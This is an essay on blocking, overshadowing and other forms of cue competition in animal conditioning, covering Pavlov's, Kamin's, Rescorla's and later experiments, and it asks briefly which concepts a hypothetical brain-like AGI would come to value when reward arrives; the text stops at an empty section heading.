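# Blocking, overshadowing and cue competition in animal conditioning, and what they predict about the values of a brain-like AGI

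## What is conditioning, and how do experimenters measure what an animal has learned?

Conditioning is a form of learning in which an animal comes to connect one event with another. In Pavlovian conditioning, named after the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, a signal such as a light or a tone comes shortly before something that matters to the animal, such as food or an electric shock. After some repetitions, the animal reacts to the signal itself. Outside the laboratory, signals usually come together. A meal may follow a smell, a sound and the sight of a particular room. Animals do not learn equally about all of these signals, and how much they learn about one depends on which others are present. Psychologists call this cue competition. Its two best-known forms are overshadowing, in which an animal learns less about a signal when a second one accompanies it, and blocking, in which an animal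 learns little about a new signal because an older one presented with it already predicts what is coming.

### Pavlov's dogs and the vocabulary of conditioning

Pavlov measured how much his dogs salivated. A minor operation moved the opening of a dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek or chin, where the experimenter could collect the saliva and count the drops. *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes a demonstration with a dog that had several times heard a metronome just before it got food. When the metronome began to beat, the dog started to salivate after nine seconds and produced eleven drops in forty-five seconds. It also turned toward the place where the food usually appeared and licked its lips.

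Food in the mouth triggers salivation faster, within one or two seconds, and does so in any dog from birth. But the sight of food, even meat, is a signal that a dog has to learn. A colleague, Dr. Zitovich, took puppies from their mother, fed them only milk for a considerable time and then showed them bread and meat, which produced no saliva. The puppies had to eat these foods several times before the sight or smell of them had any effect.

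Food in the mouth is technically called the unconditioned stimulus, and the metronome is called the conditioned stimulus. Plainer terms are *outcome*, for the event that matters to the animal without training, and *cue*, for a signal the animal can learn to treat as a predictor of the outcome. Almost anything an animal can sense will serve as a cue. In Pavlov's laboratory, Dr. Eroféeva used a strong electric current on the skin as a signal for food, and her dogs learned to respond to it by smacking their lips and salivating, with no sign of defence. However, a strong current over bone, with no muscle in between, never became a food signal.

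Pavlovian conditioning differs from training with rewards, where the animal has to do something, such as press a lever, to get food. According to Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, one practical reason researchers came to prefer Pavlovian conditioning is that the experimenter decides when each episode of learning takes place. When an animal works for its reward, its own behavior determines when the reward arrives and therefore when it learns. The experimenter's control over timing matters a great deal when a study has to present two cues together an exact number of times.

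On the usual account, the animal acquires a connection between its internal representations of the cue and the outcome. The strength of that connection is the cue's *associative strength*, which theorists write as V. Experimenters infer V from the animal's behaviour, such as how much it salivates, rather than observing it directly.

Two or more cues that come on together form a *compound*. Researchers use letters for the cues and a sign for what follows them:

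| Notation | What happens on the trial |
|---|---|
| A+ | Cue A comes on, and the outcome follows |
| AX+ | Cues A and X come on together, and the outcome follows |
| X– | Cue X comes on alone, and no outcome follows |

"Eight AX+ trials, then X–" means that the animal received A and X together eight times, each time followed by food or shock, and then received X alone, without food or shock.

In the last step, experimenters have to test one cue alone. If a rat shows strong fear when a light and a noise are presented together, it may have learned to fear the light, the noise or both. Experimenters can find out whether it fears the light by presenting the light without the noise. However, the light alone differs from what the rat experienced in training, and a weak reaction may be partly due to that change. Experimenters therefore compare groups that had the same training with both cues together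 and take the same test, but differ in what happened before that training.

### Measuring fear by what a rat stops doing

Many of the classic experiments on cue competition used rats and electric shock. Fear produces nothing as easy to count as drops of saliva, so the standard method is to give the rat something to do and measure how much a cue for shock interrupts it. W. K. Estes and B. F. Skinner introduced this method in a 1941 study, which Blackman describes in *Conditioned Suppression and the Effects of Classical Conditioning on Operant Behavior*. Their rats pressed a lever for occasional food. Every so often a tone sounded for three minutes and ended in a shock that the rats could neither avoid nor escape. The shock was apparently mild, since at first it did not noticeably disturb the pressing. But as the pairings continued, the rats slowed to about a third of their normal rate whenever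 the tone was sounding. Psychologists call this effect *conditioned suppression*.

Leon Kamin, then at McMaster University in Ontario, built his experiments on this method. *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* (Kamin, 1967) describes the procedure. Hungry rats first spent five daily two-hour sessions learning to press a bar for food pellets. The pellets came at irregular intervals, averaging two and a half minutes, which keeps a rat pressing at a steady pace. In later sessions, a cue came on four times per session for three minutes, and each time a half-second shock of one milliampere followed immediately, whatever the rat was doing. The cue was a burst of white noise, an overhead light in an otherwise dark chamber, or both together. Food remained available throughout, so a rat that stopped pressing missed some chances of a pellet.

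For each trial Kamin calculated a *suppression ratio*:

suppression ratio = presses during the cue ÷ (presses during the cue + presses in an equal period just before it)

A rat that makes 40 presses in the three minutes before the light and 40 during it scores 40/80, or 0.50. The light has had no effect, so the rat shows no learned fear. If it makes only 10 presses during the light, it scores 10/50, or 0.20. If it stops altogether, it scores 0, which is complete suppression. Lower scores therefore indicate stronger fear.

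The scale is also nonlinear. A rat with a ratio of 0.25 has cut its pressing to a third, as Estes and Skinner's rats did, even though 0.25 is halfway between the scores for no fear and complete suppression. Some laboratories avoid this by dividing the presses during the cue directly by the presses before it, so that 1.0 means no effect and the same rat scores 0.33. Blackman reasonably complains that having several formulas invites confusion. Kamin's version is the relevant one here.

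In practice, rats that have not learned to fear a cue score slightly below 0.50. Kamin gave one group of rats 24 trials of noise and shock, then showed them the light for the first time. Their median ratio was 0.44, because a sudden light in a dark box distracts a rat slightly even when it predicts nothing. A cue's ratio is therefore best compared with that of a control group like this one, and a ratio of 0.45 to a light is no evidence of learning.

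In the test, Kamin presented the cue four times without shock and reported the result of the first presentation. The rat learns from each unshocked presentation that the danger has passed, so later presentations distinguish less well between groups with different training histories. A single trial can miss weak learning, however, so Kamin sometimes used a more sensitive test. He started pairing the cue with shock again and checked whether the rat learned faster than a rat for which the cue was new. Faster learning, called "savings", reveals earlier learning too weak to appear on the first test trial.

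Suppression changes in some of the ways a measure of associative strength should. Blackman cites experiments by Kamin and his collaborators in which rats suppressed more when the shock was stronger, and others in which the intensity of the cue had a similar effect. But the rat is also hungry, so its pressing depends on food as well as fear. In a 1958 study by Stein, Sidman and Brady, rats reduced their pressing during the cue only as far as they could without losing more than about a tenth of the available food. When the cue filled a large part of the session, they kept pressing through it. Food also mattered in Lyon's 1964 study of pigeons, where a warning cue suppressed behaviour more when food was scarce than when it was plentiful. The same learned fear can therefore produce different suppression ratios under different feeding schedules. This doesn't undermine comparisons between groups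 on the same schedule, such as Kamin's, but the ratio measures behaviour, and experimenters must infer from it what the animal has learned.

### Is it enough that two events occur together?

For much of the twentieth century, the accepted view was that pairing a cue with an outcome was enough for an animal to learn the connection. Pavlov's "first and most essential requisite" was that the two coincide in time, and he added that the cue must begin first. The order made a large difference. Dr. Krestovnikov, a colleague of Pavlov's, put acid into a dog's mouth and followed it a few seconds later with the smell of vanillin. He did this 427 times, but the smell never came to produce saliva. When he reversed the order, using a different odour, 20 pairings were enough. In another case, an electric buzzer that started before the food became an effective cue after a single pairing. Pavlov set other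 conditions, including an alert and healthy dog and the absence of distractions, but he wrote that a new conditioned reflex would form without fail once an experimenter met them all.

On the *contiguity* view, named for closeness in time or space, an animal will learn to connect a neutral cue with an outcome if the cue occurs close enough to the outcome and just before it. Kamin described this in 1967 as the usual textbook statement. In *Classical Conditioning*, a translation of a 1980 chapter, Eelen (2018) points out that when earlier theorists had doubts, they were about which kinds of event could be associated. Few of them questioned whether occurring together was enough for learning.

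An experiment with one cue in a quiet room hardly tests that belief, because the animal has little else to learn about. Pavlov found that footsteps, passing vans and even the experimenter's blinking could spoil a result, so he obtained money for a special laboratory in Petrograd with soundproof compartments and a trench around the building. These precautions were sound practice for studying one cue at a time, but they excluded situations with several cues, where contiguity might fail to produce learning.

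A compound lets experimenters reproduce that situation under controlled conditions. On an AX+ trial, A and X begin and end together, so they have the same relation in time to the shock. If only closeness in time matters, the animal should learn about X as well as it would if X were trained alone, and what it has already learned about A should make no difference. Both predictions are easy to check by testing X by itself.

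Some of the evidence against the contiguity view came from experiments that did not appear to use compounds. In 1968 Robert Rescorla gave rats two-minute tones and separately varied the probability of a shock while the tone was on and while it was off. Blackman reports that when the probability was 0.40 during the tone and zero at other times, the tone later stopped the rats' pressing almost completely, with a suppression ratio near 0. When the probability was 0.40 in both conditions, the ratio was about 0.50, so the tone did not frighten these rats, even though they had received shocks during it at the same rate as the others. The rats' fear depended on how much the tone raised the chance of a shock.

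Eelen helps explain this result by noting that rats shocked at random times, regardless of the tone, become afraid of the experimental chamber as a whole. The chamber is there on every trial, so the tone is always presented in compound with it.

In a study that Eelen also describes, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave thirsty rats salty water from a tube. Each time a rat touched the tube, a light and a noise came on, so the taste, light and noise formed a compound. Some rats were then made ill, by X-rays or by a poisonous salt in the water, while others received an electric shock two seconds after drinking. Later, the rats that had been ill drank less of the salty water but ignored the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the reverse. So the rats learned to avoid different parts of the same compound depending on whether illness or shock followed it. Eelen admits that the original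 paper had rather weak methods, but other laboratories have since replicated the result often enough to establish that it is real. Later work also showed that taste and illness need not be close together in time, since animals have learned to avoid a flavour when illness came as much as 24 hours afterwards.

A similar question about compounds arises for a *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence whose learning and motivation work on the same principles as the brain's. It would have a *reward function*, a fixed rule that produces reward, and a *world-model*, its learned model of its surroundings. The parts of the world-model are its *concepts*, such as a person, a smile or a finished task. It would also have a *value function*, the learned part that predicts reward from whatever the system is perceiving or thinking, and through which some concepts come to seem worth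 pursuing. Suppose its designers arrange for reward to arrive when the system helps someone. The concept of the person's relief may be active then, but so may the concepts of the person's thanks, the room and the reward itself. The designers would much prefer the system to end up caring about the person's relief, but all these concepts are equally close in time to the reward. When a reward arrives while many concepts are active, which of them gain value?

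## Why does a cue fail to be learned when another already predicts the outcome?

Kamin showed that the contiguity view is wrong. Rats that already feared a noise learned almost nothing about a light when the two came on together just before the same shock. According to Theodor's 1965 master's thesis, *Conditioning to the Elements of a Compound Stimulus*, which Kamin supervised, Kamin first reported this blocking effect in a conference talk in October 1964. By April 1967, when he summarised the work in *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, he had used more than 1,000 rats in over 100 groups and had given up his original explanation.

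### The basic experiment and its controls

Rats in the main group first had 16 trials in which a noise ended in a shock. By the last trial, the noise stopped their bar-pressing almost completely. On the next eight trials, an overhead light came on with the noise, and the same shock followed. Kamin then presented the light alone. The table shows the median suppression ratio (lower means more fear) for these rats and three comparison groups.

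| Training before the test | Median ratio to the light |
|---|---|
| 8 trials of light and noise together | 0.05 |
| 16 trials of noise, then 8 of light and noise together | 0.45 |
| 8 trials of light and noise together, then 16 of noise | 0.25 |
| 24 trials of noise | 0.44 |

Rats that went straight to the compound trials almost stopped pressing when they saw the light. The rats with earlier noise training had the same eight pairings of light and shock, but their pressing showed no sign that they had learned from them. They scored 0.45, about the same as rats that had never seen the light before the test.

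However, the blocked rats had received 24 shocks by the time of the test, while the rats that scored 0.05 had received only eight. The group with the reversed order removes that difference. Its rats had exactly the same trials as the blocked rats, but with the compound trials first, and these rats did fear the light. They scored 0.25, so they feared it much less than the rats that scored 0.05. Kamin attributed this to the four days of noise trials between their last exposure to the light and the test. The delay makes the comparison with the blocked rats conservative. The blocked rats had seen the light much more recently, which should have increased their fear of it, but they were still less afraid.

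Theodor repeated this comparison and again found a significant difference, but the ratios were 0.42 for the blocked rats and 0.32 for the reversed order. That gap is much smaller than the one between 0.45 and 0.05, so the apparent size of blocking depends a good deal on the control group.

The rats in the reversed order met the light before they had received many shocks, so that comparison also leaves open the possibility that a history of shocks makes any later learning harder. Azorlosa and Cicala (1986), in *Blocking of conditioned suppression with 1 or 10 compound trials*, tested this with rats that were drinking water instead of pressing a bar. One group received 20 shocks without any signal before its compound trials, and it came to fear the light as much as a group with no earlier shocks. The group that heard a noise before each of its 20 shocks showed blocking. Kamin had also found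 that rats with noise training learned about the light at the normal rate if he then paired the light alone with shock, so the training prevented them from learning about the light only when the noise was also present.

Blocking also occurred under other procedures. Training on the light first blocked learning about the noise. Kamin also found complete blocking with one-minute cues, with a 3 mA shock throughout, and when the first cue was a background noise switching off. Blocking persisted when he gave one group 24 compound trials instead of eight, and the group's median ratio to the light was still 0.45.

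### Did the rats notice the light?

Kamin first tested what he called a primitive notion about attention, that the noise had become important and might occupy the rat so fully that it did not notice the light at all. Two groups learned to fear the noise over 16 trials, and then the shocks stopped. One group then heard the noise alone, while the other received the light and noise together. On the second trial without shock, the noise-only group was still almost completely suppressed, with a ratio of 0.02, but the group with the light had recovered to 0.31. A single trial without shock was enough for these rats to begin treating the compound differently from the noise.

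After eight trials without shock, the group with the light had reached a suppression ratio of 0.41. Kamin then presented the noise alone, and the ratio fell to 0.17. The rats had learned that the noise was safe when the light was on but still feared it on its own, so they must have seen the light.

In that experiment the light had also had a slight effect the first time it appeared, before the rats could know that no shock was coming. Kamin checked this in all 153 rats that had received 16 noise trials followed by at least one compound trial. Their median ratio was 0.02 on the last noise trial and 0.15 on the first compound trial. It rose in 106 of the rats, fell in 17 and stayed the same in 30. The light had therefore weakened their suppression, and since nothing else had changed, they must have noticed it. Kamin pointed out that simple distraction would not explain the result, because a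 rat that stops to investigate a light presses the bar less, and these rats pressed more. He called the finding "clearly fatal" to his original idea.

The idea could still hold in a weaker form, in which the rat notices the light the first time, finds that the usual shock follows, and then ignores the light as redundant. Kamin tested this with the more sensitive savings measure, pairing the light alone with shock four times after the usual training. Rats that had received eight compound trials learned faster than rats that had received only noise, with a median ratio over the four trials of 0.28 compared with 0.38. Blocking was therefore not quite total, and the single test with the light had missed a little learning.

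He then trained another group with the light present on only one compound trial, followed by seven more trials of noise alone. Its median was also 0.28. The seven further pairings of light and shock had added nothing measurable, so all of the slight learning about the light came from the first pairing.

This is consistent with rats ignoring the light after one trial, but it is equally consistent with rats still noticing the light after the shock had stopped producing any learning about it. Kamin considered this version of the attention theory a strategic retreat, because it allowed that rats attended to the light for a single trial.

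Two further experiments in Kamin's April report seemed to favour it. In one, rats that already feared the noise were given a three-minute light followed by a shock, and the noise sounded only during the last five seconds of the light. They learned about the light more slowly than rats that received the light alone, and at the same rate as rats whose light went off five seconds before the shock. The noise did not slow learning if it sounded during the first five seconds of the light, or if the rats had no earlier training with it. Kamin wrote that it was as if the animal could not see the light while the noise was on.

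In the other experiment, the rats would have benefited from learning about the light. After 16 noise-shock trials, Kamin alternated compound trials that ended in shock with noise trials that did not, so only the light signaled whether a shock would follow. Over 16 of these trials, the rats showed no sign of telling the two kinds of trial apart, and afterwards they did not fear the light. Rats that began with the alternating trials, without the earlier noise training, learned the difference well and scored 0.13 to the light.

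### When the first cue predicts the shock only partly

The amount of blocking depended on how well the rats had learned about the noise. Kamin found that when rats had four noise trials instead of 16, their suppression ratio to the light was 0.26, roughly halfway between full learning and none. Eight noise trials were enough to block learning about the light completely.

Kamin also reversed the noise training through *extinction*, in which an animal receives a cue repeatedly without the outcome until it stops responding. He gave one group four noise-shock trials and then 12 presentations of the noise without shock, which removed nearly all of their fear. When these rats went on to the compound trials, they learned about the light normally. Their ratio did not differ significantly from that of rats with no noise training, and it was significantly lower than 0.26. Another group received the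 same 12 presentations after the compound trials instead, and it showed no fear of the light. Blocking therefore depends on whether the rat still expects a shock from the noise when the light is introduced.

Theodor's thesis had already led Kamin to a similar conclusion indirectly. Theodor tested the attention theory by varying the loudness of the noise, since a faint noise should compete less well with a light. After training with noises of 50, 60 and 80 decibels, the median ratios to the light were 0.21, 0.34 and 0.42, so the faintest noise blocked least, as predicted. But the rats had also learned less about the faint noise, and after 16 trials the 50-decibel group was still significantly less afraid of its noise than the 80-decibel group. Theodor concluded that it would be foolhardy to credit the result to loudness when incomplete learning could explain it.

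When Kamin added the light, suppression in the loud-noise group weakened for one trial and then returned to its earlier level. It took two trials to return with the 60-decibel noise and seven with the faintest noise. The longer suppression remained incomplete, the more the rats learned about the light. Individual rats in the 50-decibel group showed the same pattern. Those that suppressed less on the early compound trials later feared the light more (a rank correlation of −0.58). Differences in general fearfulness would produce the opposite result, because a rat that scares easily should suppress more on both occasions. With only 11 rats in the group, the correlation is suggestive at best, but it turned Kamin's attention from the light to what the rat expected when the shock arrived.

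### Changing the shock

If blocking happens because the noise already predicts the shock, it should disappear when the shock differs from the one the noise predicts. Kamin trained rats with the noise and a 1 mA shock as usual, then raised the shock to 4 mA when he added the light. These rats learned to fear the light, with a median ratio of 0.14 compared with 0.45 in the standard group. Psychologists now call this *unblocking*.

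Kamin also tested whether a strong shock is so painful that rats learn about everything that comes before it. He gave another group 4 mA shocks from the beginning, with eight noise trials and then eight compound trials. Its ratio was 0.36, significantly higher than 0.14 and not significantly different from 0.45, although with at most 20 rats per group he could have missed a small reduction in blocking. Because the strong shock had little effect on rats that were used to it, he attributed the earlier result to the change in shock strength.

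Kamin then tried to surprise the rats without making the shock stronger. He had come to suspect that an unexpected shock makes an animal review its memory of what just happened, and that it connects the light with the shock during this review. If so, a surprise shortly after the trial might also work. Once the rats had learned to fear the noise, he gave them compound trials with the normal shock and followed each trial with an extra shock five seconds later. This time the rats learned to fear the light.

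Kamin had evidence that two shocks in quick succession did not simply act as one stronger shock. Untrained rats learn faster with a 4 mA shock than with a 1 mA shock, but untrained rats given the extra shock from the start learned no faster than usual. He took more seriously the possibility that the extra shock made the rats more alert on later trials. His experiment could not separate this from looking back, because every compound trial except the last was followed by another.

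*A Model for Pavlovian Learning* (Pearce and Hall, 1980) describes a 1977 experiment in which Nicholas Mackintosh and two colleagues tested the two explanations against each other. Their rats had four trials of light and shock, then one or two trials with a tone added to the light. For some of the rats, a surprising second shock came ten seconds after the first. If a surprise made the rat look back, one such trial should have increased learning about the tone, but it did not. Among rats that had two trials with the tone, those that received the extra shock on the first learned more about the tone, whether or not they received another on the second. The surprise had affected learning on the next trial, as the alertness explanation predicts. This is strong evidence against Kamin's idea of looking back, at least as an explanation of the extra shock's effect.

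Later work gave more support to the idea that surprise itself is important. Pearce and Hall also report an experiment in which Anthony Dickinson, Hall and Mackintosh trained rats with a cue that signalled two shocks, eight seconds apart. When the experimenters added a new cue and left out the second shock, the rats learned about the new cue, even though they were now receiving less shock. Rats that continued to receive both shocks showed the usual blocking.

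### Learning only from surprises

By 1967 Kamin thought that the rats perceived the light well and that the explanation lay in the shock. He proposed that an outcome strengthens an animal's connection between a cue and that outcome only if it provokes some "mental work", which happens only when the outcome surprises the animal. In ordinary conditioning the first few shocks surprise the rat, so it learns quickly. As it comes to expect the shock, learning slows and finally stops. The rat doesn't learn to connect a light added at this stage with the shock, because the noise already leads it to expect the shock.

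The slight learning on the first compound trial also fits this account. The new light makes the rat a little less certain that a shock is coming, so it presses more than on the previous trial. The shock is then mildly surprising, and the rat learns something about the light. By the next trial its certainty has usually returned. A rat that has had only four noise trials, or whose fear of the noise Kamin had extinguished, is less certain of the shock to begin with and has more to learn.

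Kamin admitted that part of this reasoning was "completely circular". He had no separate measure of surprise, so he inferred it from incomplete suppression: a rat still pressing during the cues could not have been fully expecting the shock. In the experiment with alternating trials, the rats received the noise without shock on every other trial, yet they did not learn about the light. The trials without shock seemingly gave them good reason to be unsure of the noise, and so to be surprised by the shocks on the compound trials. The surprise account can explain their failure to learn only by taking their continued suppression as proof that they still expected a shock every time.

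The first compound trial offers a more direct test. If surprise governs learning, a rat already well trained with one cue should learn less about an added cue on that trial than a rat with no earlier training. In a 1975 experiment that Pearce and Hall describe, Mackintosh found that both groups learned equally about the added cue on the first trial, and that blocking began only on the second. Azorlosa and Cicala instead found that, after a single compound trial, rats with earlier noise training were clearly less afraid of the light than rats without it. They suggested that the untrained rats in several of Mackintosh's experiments had learned so little in one trial that there was nothing to block. That criticism is reasonable, but it does not apply to a 1983 study by Dickinson, Nicholas and Mackintosh, in which rats with earlier training learned substantially about the added cue in one compound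 trial. Surprise may therefore be only part of the explanation, and a change in attention to the added cue may develop from the second trial onward.

Under Kamin's hypothesis, how much an animal learned from a pairing depended on what it expected beforehand, so the same light and shock, equally close together, could produce strong fear in one rat and almost none in another. He hoped that further experiments would make surprise measurable and his reasoning less circular. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner quantified surprise as the difference between the outcome an animal receives and the outcome it expects from all the cues present.

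## When both cues are new, which one gets the credit?

Kamin's blocked rats had learned to fear the noise before they first saw the light. Even when all the cues are new, an animal learns more about some than about others. It usually learns more about the more intense cue, but intensity can matter little if another cue predicts the outcome more reliably. The outcome also matters, because a rat may readily connect a cue with illness but hardly connect it with shock.

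### Strong cues and weak cues

Overshadowing first appeared in Pavlov's laboratory. Dr. Palladin gave a dog a touch and a temperature of 0°C on its skin at the same time, followed by acid. When he tested the cues separately, the dog salivated to the touch but not to the cold. Dr. Zeliony got the same result with a tone and three electric lamps as signals for food. His dog responded to the tone but not to the lamps, even though he had muffled the tone in a wooden box lined with wool. Pavlov reports that further training with both cues together made no difference, but that a dog could easily learn about either ineffective cue when it was paired alone with the outcome.

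Pavlov attributed the effect to a difference in strength between the cues. It is hard to compare the strength of a touch with that of a cold stimulus, but easier to compare two sounds. In one of Zeliony's experiments, a whistle and a tone seemed equally loud to the human ear, and after they were trained together, each produced 19 drops of saliva in a minute. When Zeliony combined the whistle with a weaker tone, the whistle later produced seven drops in half a minute and the tone only one. Pavlov assumed that the same rule held for cues to different senses, but he recognised that this still had to be tested, for example by combining a very weak sound with a very strong light.

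Kamin ran a version of this test about forty years later. Summaries of the Russian records indicated that at least some of Pavlov's dogs had learned about the stronger cue in earlier experiments, so he worried that their overshadowing might really have been blocking. He therefore used rats with no previous training and gave them a light and a noise together from the start. The table shows the median suppression ratio for each cue tested alone (lower means more fear).

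| Cues trained together | Shock | Ratio to the light | Ratio to the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and 80-decibel noise | 1 mA | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Light and 50-decibel noise | 1 mA | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Light and either noise | 4 mA | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

With the faint noise and the ordinary shock, the rats learned about the light but almost nothing about the noise. They had eight training trials, while the rats with the louder noise had 16, so the two rows are not perfectly comparable. But Kamin also used the more sensitive savings test, in which he then paired the faint noise alone with shock, and the rats learned about the noise no faster than rats that had never heard it.

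Kamin emphasised that the rats with the louder noise had learned about both cues, but the light may still have taken some of the credit from the noise. In his blocking experiments, 16 trials with the same noise alone brought the ratio down to 0.02, well below the 0.25 in the table. Part of this gap may come from the test itself, where the rats trained with both cues heard the noise without the light for the first time.

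### Blocking within training

Kamin suggested that overshadowing and blocking have the same cause. At first, the rat connects each cue with the shock independently, but it learns faster about the stronger one. After a few trials the strong cue already predicts the shock, so the rat stops learning about the weak cue before it has learned much. The strong cue gains its head start during the compound trials, whereas in a blocking experiment the experimenter provides it beforehand.

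Rats trained with one cue at a time learned at speeds consistent with this explanation. The light alone produced almost complete suppression by the fifth trial, before the 50-decibel noise alone had much effect. Rats learned about the light and the 80-decibel noise at similar speeds, so neither cue should have had time to block the other.

The 4 mA shock provided a stricter test. Kamin knew that rats learn very quickly about any cue, faint or loud, when the shock is intense. The light would then have little or no head start, although its strength relative to the noise would be unchanged. If relative strength alone decided the result, the faint noise should still have lost. Instead, rats trained with the light and the faint noise almost completely stopped pressing when either cue came on alone. This is good evidence that a cue's intensity affects the competition mainly through the speed of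 learning. Kamin admitted he did not know how much a rat had to learn about one cue before it stopped learning about the other.

The American psychologist Clark Hull had earlier attributed overshadowing to the way it was tested. A faint noise alone is very different from a faint noise with a bright light, so a rat might not respond to the noise alone even if it had learned something about it. Kamin replied that the effect also showed up during training. Rats learned faster with the light and a loud noise together than with either alone, but adding the faint noise to the light did not speed up learning. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because rats learned about the light so quickly that a little extra fear of the noise would have been hard to detect. The savings test answers Hull better because it doesn't rely on the rat's first reaction to the noise to detect earlier learning.

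*Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (Sosa and Treviño, 2026) reviews two findings that complicate Kamin's account. In the first, James and Wagner gave rats a single pairing of a compound with shock, and afterwards each cue alone interrupted the rats' licking less than the compound did. Neither cue could have blocked the other on that trial, because the rats had not yet learned anything about either. Hull's explanation could cover this result, though, since each cue alone differed from the compound used in training. The second finding is that two cues with similar *salience* (how noticeable they are) can overshadow each other when both are weak, but not when both are strong. This may be compatible with Kamin's account if animals learn about two strong cues so quickly that neither has time to interfere with the other.

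Pavlov had some evidence that the order of learning mattered. In one experiment, a dog learned about two cues separately before it received them together, and neither cue overshadowed the other. He considered the conditions perfect but had only one case.

Pavlov also found that an overshadowed cue could still have some influence. Palladin kept following the compound with the outcome, but occasionally gave the dog the stronger cue alone, with no outcome. The dog stopped responding to the stronger cue alone but responded to the compound as much as ever. Pavlov concluded that the weaker cue had been an important part of the compound all along. But the dog could also have learned about the weaker cue during this extra training, when only that cue showed that the outcome would follow.

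### How reliable is each cue?

A strong cue can still be a poor predictor. In Rescorla's 1968 study, rats feared a tone only if it raised the chance of a shock. In the first of its two experiments, 24 rats heard 12 two-minute tones in each of five daily sessions. One group received 12 shocks per session at random times, and on average 2.4 of these fell during a tone. A second group received shocks on the same schedule, except that those outside the tones were left out. The second group later feared the tone, but the first did not.

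The rats with random shocks had received five times as many shocks in total, which might have affected their learning in some other way. Rescorla (1968), in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, controlled for this by giving a third group only 2.4 shocks per session, again at random times. These rats did not fear the tone either.

His second experiment used 80 rats in ten groups and varied the chance of a shock per two-minute period, both during the tone and at other times. For any given chance of a shock during the tone, the rats feared the tone less when shocks were more frequent at other times. Rats with a 0.1 chance during the tone and none at other times feared the tone more than rats with a 0.4 chance at all times. Over the whole of training, the first group received about six shocks during the tone and the second about 24.

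Rescorla proposed that shocks during the tone had built up fear of it, while shocks at other times had built up an opposing inhibition. He noted that it was perhaps only by chance that the two balanced when shocks were equally likely with or without the tone. Competition between the tone and the experimental chamber explains the balance more naturally, because if shocks are no more likely during the tone, it adds nothing to what the chamber already predicts.

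If this explanation is right, we might expect rats that received many shocks outside the tone to fear the chamber and therefore press the lever less in general. Rescorla found no reliable difference in their normal pressing, but he could easily have missed this fear, because he gave all the rats two sessions without shock before the test and, in the second experiment, delivered the shocks in separate chambers.

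Whether random shocks leave rats unafraid of a cue may also depend on the procedure. In a master's thesis at McMaster, Kremer (1968) reported pilot work in which rats pressed less during a cue even though it had been timed randomly relative to the shocks. One possible reason is that shocks can make an animal react more strongly to neutral stimuli. Kremer cites a 1934 experiment by Sears, in which goldfish that had received only shocks began to react to a previously neutral stimulus much as they reacted to shock. This is a reason to be cautious about the finding that random shocks produce no fear of the cue, but it doesn't explain why the rats in Rescorla's ten groups feared the tone to such different degrees.

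### The same cue with different companions

Rescorla varied how well the tone itself predicted shock. In 1968, Wagner, Logan, Haberlandt and Price instead kept one cue's relation to the outcome constant and varied how well the accompanying cues predicted the outcome. That cue, X, appeared on every trial with either A or B.

| Group | Trials with A | Trials with B | How often the outcome followed X |
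|---|---|---|---|
| Companions predict the outcome | AX+ every time | BX– every time | Half the time |
| Companions do not predict the outcome | AX+ half the time, AX– half the time | BX+ half the time, BX– half the time | Half the time |

In both groups, the outcome followed X half the time and never occurred without X. *The role of common elements in the redundancy effect* (Uengoer, Lachnit and Pearce, 2020) reports that in all three experiments in the 1968 study, animals responded less to X alone when A and B had signalled whether the outcome would occur. Psychologists call this the *relative validity* effect.

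The result extends Rescorla's finding. X raised the chance of the outcome by the same amount in both groups, so an account based on each cue's own contingency would predict equal learning. Wagner concluded that how much an animal learns about a cue depends on how well the animal can predict the outcome from all the cues present. This idea became the basis of his 1972 equation with Rescorla. The experiment also shows that one cue can outcompete another without earlier training, because A and X were both new when training began and A became the better predictor only during the trials.

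Animals do not treat all uninformative cues alike. In 2012 Pearce and three colleagues trained pigeons with A+ and AX+ trials, as in a blocking experiment, mixed with BY+ and CY– trials, as in a relative validity experiment. Both X and Y were redundant, since A predicted the outcome whenever X was present, and B or C showed whether it would follow Y. Yet the pigeons responded more to X than to Y.

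Uengoer and colleagues found a similar difference in people. In their first experiment, 72 students played the part of a doctor and learned which foods gave a patient stomach ache. They judged X a more likely cause than Y, whether they had learned about A beforehand or at the same time as AX. One difference is that stomach ache had followed X every time but Y only half the time. How often the outcome follows a cue may therefore still matter, even when better predictors are available. The researchers instead suggest that learned changes in attention explain the result.

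### Some cues belong with some outcomes

Garcia and Koelling's rats avoided the taste of the water after illness but the light and noise after shock. Intensity and reliability cannot explain this result. If the taste were the stronger cue, the rats should have avoided it after shock too. A difference between the outcomes alone cannot explain the result either, because a more effective outcome should increase learning about all the cues. For this reason, Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, considers the reversal the great strength of the design.

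Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper at first, with some reviewers complaining of too many treatments and others of too few. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a certain size but not a certain taste, and illness did the reverse.

But these early experiments had no control groups. In 1976 Rescorla and Peter Holland pointed out a serious alternative explanation, that shock might temporarily make a rat more sensitive to all sights and sounds, and illness to all tastes. The rat might then avoid the light after a shock without having connected the two. Domjan and his student Van Miller found such effects. Rats that had just received a shock avoided a light or a noise, whichever was new to them, and rats that were ill drank less of a new sweet solution. Both effects were brief,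 with the one from shock gone after five minutes and the one from illness gone within six hours.

Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment whose results these effects could not explain. Each rat had a single training trial, in which licking a tube produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by shock or illness. The next day, the rats that had been shocked were made ill and the others were shocked, so all had experienced both. At the test four days later, the rats almost completely avoided the light if shock had followed it and the saccharin if illness had followed it. They showed no sign of having connected the light with illness or the saccharin with shock.

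In Garcia and Koelling's study, the taste might have overshadowed the light in the rats that became ill. Miller and Domjan gave each rat only one of the two cues, and their rats still failed to connect the light with illness. So the selectivity does not come from competition, though it can determine which cue the rat learns about when several are present. It is not absolute, since Domjan notes that other researchers have used shock to teach rats to avoid a taste under very different conditions.

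A theory of cue competition therefore cannot use a single ranking of cues by salience for all outcomes. A taste may be a strong cue for illness and a very weak one for shock. Domjan adds that the finding shows equally that learning to fear a shock is selective, though people tend to see it as evidence of something special about poisoning.

### When one cue helps another

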